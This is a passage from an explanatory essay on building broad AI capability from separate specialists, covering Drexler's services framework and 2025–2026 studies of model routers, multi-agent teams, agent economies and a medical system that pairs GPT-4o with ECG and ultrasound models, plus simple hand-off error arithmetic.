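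These examples combine skills that models with a common ancestor already represent in similar ways. All three models that Akiba's team merged came from Mistral 7B. A chess engine such as Leela has a different network design from a language model and produces moves instead of words, so a developer cannot average their weights or compare their probabilities token by token. To use both, the developer has to keep them separate and connect them.

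## Systems that coordinate separate specialists

A developer can connect separate models in three ways. A router can read each request and send it to one model, a team of models can work on the same task and exchange messages, or a general model can run the task and call specialised programs as tools. Unlike weight merging, these methods work even when the parts share no internal structure.

### General intelligence as a collection of services

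Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that separate systems could provide general intelligence without any single general agent. His report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), describes AI systems as services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. Drexler expected developers to keep adding services until the services covered nearly everything people do.

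AI research is a set of tasks, so services could take over that work too. One service in the collection could then develop new services to fill any gap in the collection's abilities. Drexler's slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, summarize this claim as "Automated service development is general intelligence."

Drexler thought the best way for developers to build broad capabilities was to combine focused ones, which they can train in parallel. The services he describes do narrow tasks but can have wide knowledge. A translation service, for example, needs to know a lot about the world. Many services could therefore start from the same broadly trained model.

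Drexler's proposal depends on the service that develops the others. That service would have to define an unfamiliar task, find data for it and recognise a good result, all of which takes general ability. The proposal therefore concentrates the problem of generality in one service but does not remove it. Armstrong had listed a similar possibility in 2014, a system that excels at programming special-purpose sub-programs.

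The other difficulty is connecting the services, which Armstrong's commenters raised about the social bot and the stock-market predictor. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in teams of language models. A single agent can consult everything it has done, but team members have to compress their information into messages, which leave some of it out.

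How much information a specialist needs to pass on depends on what the receiving system has to do. A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so an engine can convey its choice in about five bits. That is enough for a system that only has to play the move, but a system that has to explain it is missing almost everything the engine computed.

### Routers that pick one model

A router needs no messages between models, because only one model answers each question. Companies sell routers mainly as a way to save money, by sending easy questions to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings, using 800 questions in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and office work. For each question, they recorded which model the router chose, then ran that model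 themselves to measure every cost the same way.

They compared each router with choosing at random between two models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in proportions that matched the router's average cost. Flash was only 1.6 percentage points less accurate than Opus and cost 96% less. If Opus costs 100 units per question, Flash costs 4, and using Opus for a random quarter of questions and Flash for the rest costs 28 on average. A router that costs 28 units per question is worth using only if it is more accurate than that random mix.

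None of them was. The table shows each router's accuracy minus that of the random choice, in percentage points.

| Router | Settings tested | Best setting | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Nadir | 2 | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| OpenRouter | 6 | −2.0 | −8.8 |
| Microsoft Azure | 2 | −2.2 | −8.4 |
| Not Diamond | 2 | −4.1 | −8.8 |
| Orca | 1 | −10.5 | −10.5 |

Chance could explain the gap only for vLLM's router, which the researchers had fitted to their own training questions. The routers also did not beat random choice when it was limited to the models available to them.

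One reason is that the routers hardly responded to difficulty. Wang and colleagues trace this to the usual way of judging routers, by accuracy for a given cost. They use a formula from human testing, the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer is:

σ(θ − d)

Here θ is the model's capability, d is the question's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Suppose a strong model has a capability of 2 and a weak one has 0. On a question of difficulty 1, their chances of answering correctly are 73% and 27%, so using the strong model adds 46 percentage points. On a very hard question, of difficulty 5, their chances are about 5% and 1%, so it adds only 4. A router that maximises accuracy for its cost therefore gains little by sending the hardest questions to the strongest model.

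The same standard favours sending questions with short answers to the expensive model, because short answers cost less. Five of the 14 settings tended to use more expensive models for questions with shorter answers, even though those questions are usually easier. Many routers also sent nearly all the questions from a given benchmark to one model, regardless of difficulty.

The researchers built a router without these faults, and it still did no better than random choice. They then calculated how well a router could do if it were given every question's difficulty and they chose its models and cut-off points using the test results. Even then, the best pair of models never scored more than one point below the best larger set.

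### The test for specialisation

A larger set of models would be useful if different models were good at different things. To test this, Wang and colleagues added a term to the formula:

σ(θ − d + p · f)

The list f describes the question with k numbers, and the list p gives the model's particular strength on each. If k is 0, models differ only in overall capability. Raising k to 8 reduced the prediction error only from 0.27 to 0.24. The error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual outcome, so if the logarithms are natural, the typical probability rose from about 76% to 79%.

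The test favoured specialisation because it used other models' results on the same question, which a router in practice would not have. The small improvement is consistent with the finding that one dimension accounts for most of the variation in AI benchmark scores.

But all 26 models in the study were general language models, and the questions were ones they could attempt. A protein-structure model or a chess engine would fail nearly all 800 questions and still be far ahead in its own field. Intern-S1-Pro beat GPT-5.2 by 42 points on biological sequences, and a router could easily recognise such questions and send them to Intern-S1-Pro.

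Wang and colleagues found that on an older and more varied set of models, choosing a model by the question's source worked better than choosing by its difficulty. Their study is strong evidence that routing among similar generalists gains little, but it has almost no bearing on routing to systems like AlphaFold. Even a perfect router can only match the best available model on each question, so it cannot answer a question that requires combining knowledge from two models.

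### Teams that exchange messages

Kim and colleagues tested whether a team can do more than its members. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and a final step puts their outputs together without checking them.
- **Centralised:** one agent assigns the work and reviews the results.
- **Decentralised:** all the agents exchange messages over several rounds.
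- **Hybrid:** one agent directs the work, and the others can also contact each other.

They ran these designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. Every design had the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps, so each agent in a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with a team.

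| Tasks | Single agent | Highest reported change | Lowest reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all the tasks and designs, teams lowered performance by 0.3%, but the effect varied widely. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third studies its operations. A centralised team that worked this way raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%.

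Agents cannot usefully divide the task of crafting an object in Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite into place and crafts the wall. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third did the crafting. Their messages to each other used up steps that the single agent could use for the task.

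Teams also tended to do worse once the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, since there was less left to gain. This is a rough rule, because decentralised teams improved slightly on office work despite a single-agent score of 62.9%. The formula behind it predicts only about 37% of the variation in performance across combinations the researchers held back. The software and command-line results rest on just 20 tasks per combination, so small differences there mean little.

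In these 260 combinations, each team consisted of copies of one model, so its members had different assignments but the same knowledge. The gains in finance came from dividing attention among them. A team of true specialists could gain more because each would have knowledge the others lacked, but they might also find one another harder to understand.

### When it helps to understand one's teammates

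*Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026) studied that kind of understanding directly. Its agents are simple search programs, each controlling some of 32 numbers that together determine a shared score. A specialist in this study can interpret the actions of few other agents, and a generalist those of many. The researchers varied how far an agent could change its numbers in one step. The table shows the scores that groups of eight agents reached and how many steps they took.

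| Change allowed per step | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the range | 0.956 in 11 steps | 0.896 in 14 steps |
| 1% | 0.937 in 76 steps | 0.873 in 59 steps |
| 0.1% | 0.628 in 97 steps | 0.674 in 91 steps |

An agent that understands its teammates has to consider their numbers as well as its own. With eight agents, each controls four numbers. If every number had ten possible settings, a specialist would have 10,000 combinations to consider and a full generalist would have 10^32. Having more combinations makes good solutions harder to find when agents can make large changes. When they can make only tiny changes, they mainly need to know which direction improves the score, and information about the other agents helps them work that out.

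The kind of task also mattered. Dense links between agents raised performance by 1.60 standard deviations on tasks that required close coordination, but lowered it by 0.55 on tasks with competing objectives, where performance was best when a few generalists mediated between specialists. These agents have no language or expertise, so the effect sizes may not carry over to real AI teams. But the experiment shows that giving every part access to every other part can make a system worse, even when the messages are perfectly accurate.

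### An economy in which specialists survived

A developer could also use a market to choose which agents do the work. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) gave agents money and had them bid for the right to act. The highest bidder takes the next step and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Suppose a search agent bids 2 and finds a document, then a calculation agent bids 5, uses the document and earns a reward of 10. The search agent gains 3 and the calculation agent gains 5, so both profit even though only the calculation agent received the reward.

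Agents also pay rent. The system makes altered copies of rich agents and replaces bankrupt ones with revised versions. It sets a new agent's bid just above its rivals' bids, which guarantees the new agent at least one chance to act.

On financial research, agents that each had one of four tools averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with all four. In mathematics, the economy's best run scored 57.0%, against 51.9% for the single agent, but its average run scored only 43.9%.

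Qi and colleagues then added a generalist with every tool to the financial economy, to see whether it would take over. Its descendants multiplied briefly after about ten tasks, then fell back to a single agent. Specialists in company filings and in web search each grew to between five and eight agents. The researchers found that the specialists' instructions became more precise, while the generalist's became a long list of advice for many situations.

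All these agents used the same underlying model and differed only in their instructions and tools. The result therefore shows that narrow instructions can beat broad ones, not that a narrowly trained model would beat a broadly trained one. The economy is also a limited version of Drexler's service that develops services, because it can write new instructions but cannot train an agent in a skill the underlying model lacks.

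### A general model that calls specialists

A general model that uses tools keeps track of the whole task and calls a tool only where it needs one. Kim and colleagues count such a system as a single agent because one model makes all the decisions. A language model connected to the chess engine Leela could transcribe a position, get the best move from Leela and then return to a legal question. It would play chess at Leela's level as long as it copied the position and the move correctly. The combined system would perform at a high level in more domains than either part, although neither part would gain the other's skill.

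Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this arrangement in medicine in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026). Their system, HetMedAgent, combines the general model GPT-4o with two small specialist models that have 56 million parameters in total. One interprets written reports of heart ultrasound scans, and the other interprets electrocardiogram images. Each writes its finding in words, and GPT-4o uses both findings to predict whether a patient will be admitted to hospital for heart disease within 180 days, whether the cause will be heart failure, and whether the stay will be long.

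The table shows average results for up to 613 cases. AUROC is the chance that a system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

| System | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.671 | 0.625 |
| Meditron, the best medical language model tested | 0.732 | 0.694 |
| GPT-4o with the ECG specialist | 0.734 | 0.692 |
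| GPT-4o with the ultrasound specialist | 0.752 | 0.711 |
| GPT-4o with both | 0.798 | 0.773 |

The combination beat both the general model and the specialised language models. Adding the two specialists raised the AUROC by 0.127, while replacing GPT-4o with any of five other general models changed it by at most 0.034. The specialists therefore improved performance more than switching general models did, at least among models of that generation.

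The researchers did not score the ultrasound and ECG specialists alone on these predictions, so the table does not show how much GPT-4o added to them. The specialists supply test results as well as expertise, so some of the gain may come from having more information. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer general model might need less help. Nearly all the cases came from one institution.

HetMedAgent also illustrates the problem with interfaces. The ECG specialist reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a finding of at most 50 tokens, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that text may lose spatial detail. The system gives GPT-4o a weight for each finding, based on the specialist's confidence and how far it disagrees with the others. With only two specialists, each disagrees with the other by the same amount, so disagreement cannot affect their relative weights. If their confidence scores are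 0.9 and 0.6, the weights are 60% and 40% whether or not the findings conflict. A third specialist could help identify which of the two was the outlier.

### What hand-offs cost

Every transfer between parts is a chance for something to go wrong. Suppose a project needs ten hand-offs and each one works 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole project succeeds with a probability of:

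0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Checking can recover much of this loss. Suppose a checker catches 80% of errors, never rejects good work, and has each rejected hand-off repeated once. Each hand-off then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, and all ten succeed about 89% of the time. This takes ten checks and, on average, less than half an extra hand-off. If the checker reviewed only the final result and had the whole project repeated once after a rejection, the success rate would be 79%, with an average of about three extra hand-offs. Early checks are better because they stop an error before later steps build on it.

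In practice, errors are often not independent. If the same difficult 5% of projects caused every failure, the other 95% would succeed. But a checker based on the same model might make the same mistakes and fail to catch them. A compiler or a chess engine is a safer check on a language model because it works very differently.

The evidence from real teams is less clear than the arithmetic. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors created 17.2 times as much extra work in independent teams as in a single agent, and 4.4 times as much in centralised teams, where one agent reviews the results. These figures are based on the number of tokens the agents used. The teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the measure of extra work no longer helped to predict performance.

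### When separate parts beat one model

Consider a step that a general model gets right with probability g and a specialist with probability s. If a hand-off works with probability h, and a failed hand-off ruins the step, calling the specialist pays when:

s × h > g

In Partly's tests, the car-repair specialist found the right part 75% of the time and the best general model 63%. If hand-offs to the specialist worked 95% of the time, it would succeed 71% of the time, so it would still be worth calling. A specialist that was right 66% of the time would succeed only 63% of the time after the hand-off, no better than the general model. With the same hand-offs, even a perfect specialist would do worse than a general model that succeeds more than 95% of the time.

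Using a separate specialist therefore has the clearest advantage when it can do something the general model does badly and return the answer in a compact form. Choosing chess moves and identifying car parts meet both conditions. Dividing a task among copies of the same model helps in fewer cases, mainly when the pieces are independent, as in financial research. When each step depends on the details of the last, one model with the whole history is usually better.

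Adding tools is an easy way to increase the number of domains in which a system exceeds human experts, since each new specialist doesn't interfere with the others. Tools help less with a project that needs several skills at once, because the general model still has to decide what to ask, notice when two answers conflict and divide the work among the specialists. Everything they find also has to pass through the general model, a bottleneck much like the one in the brain's global workspace.
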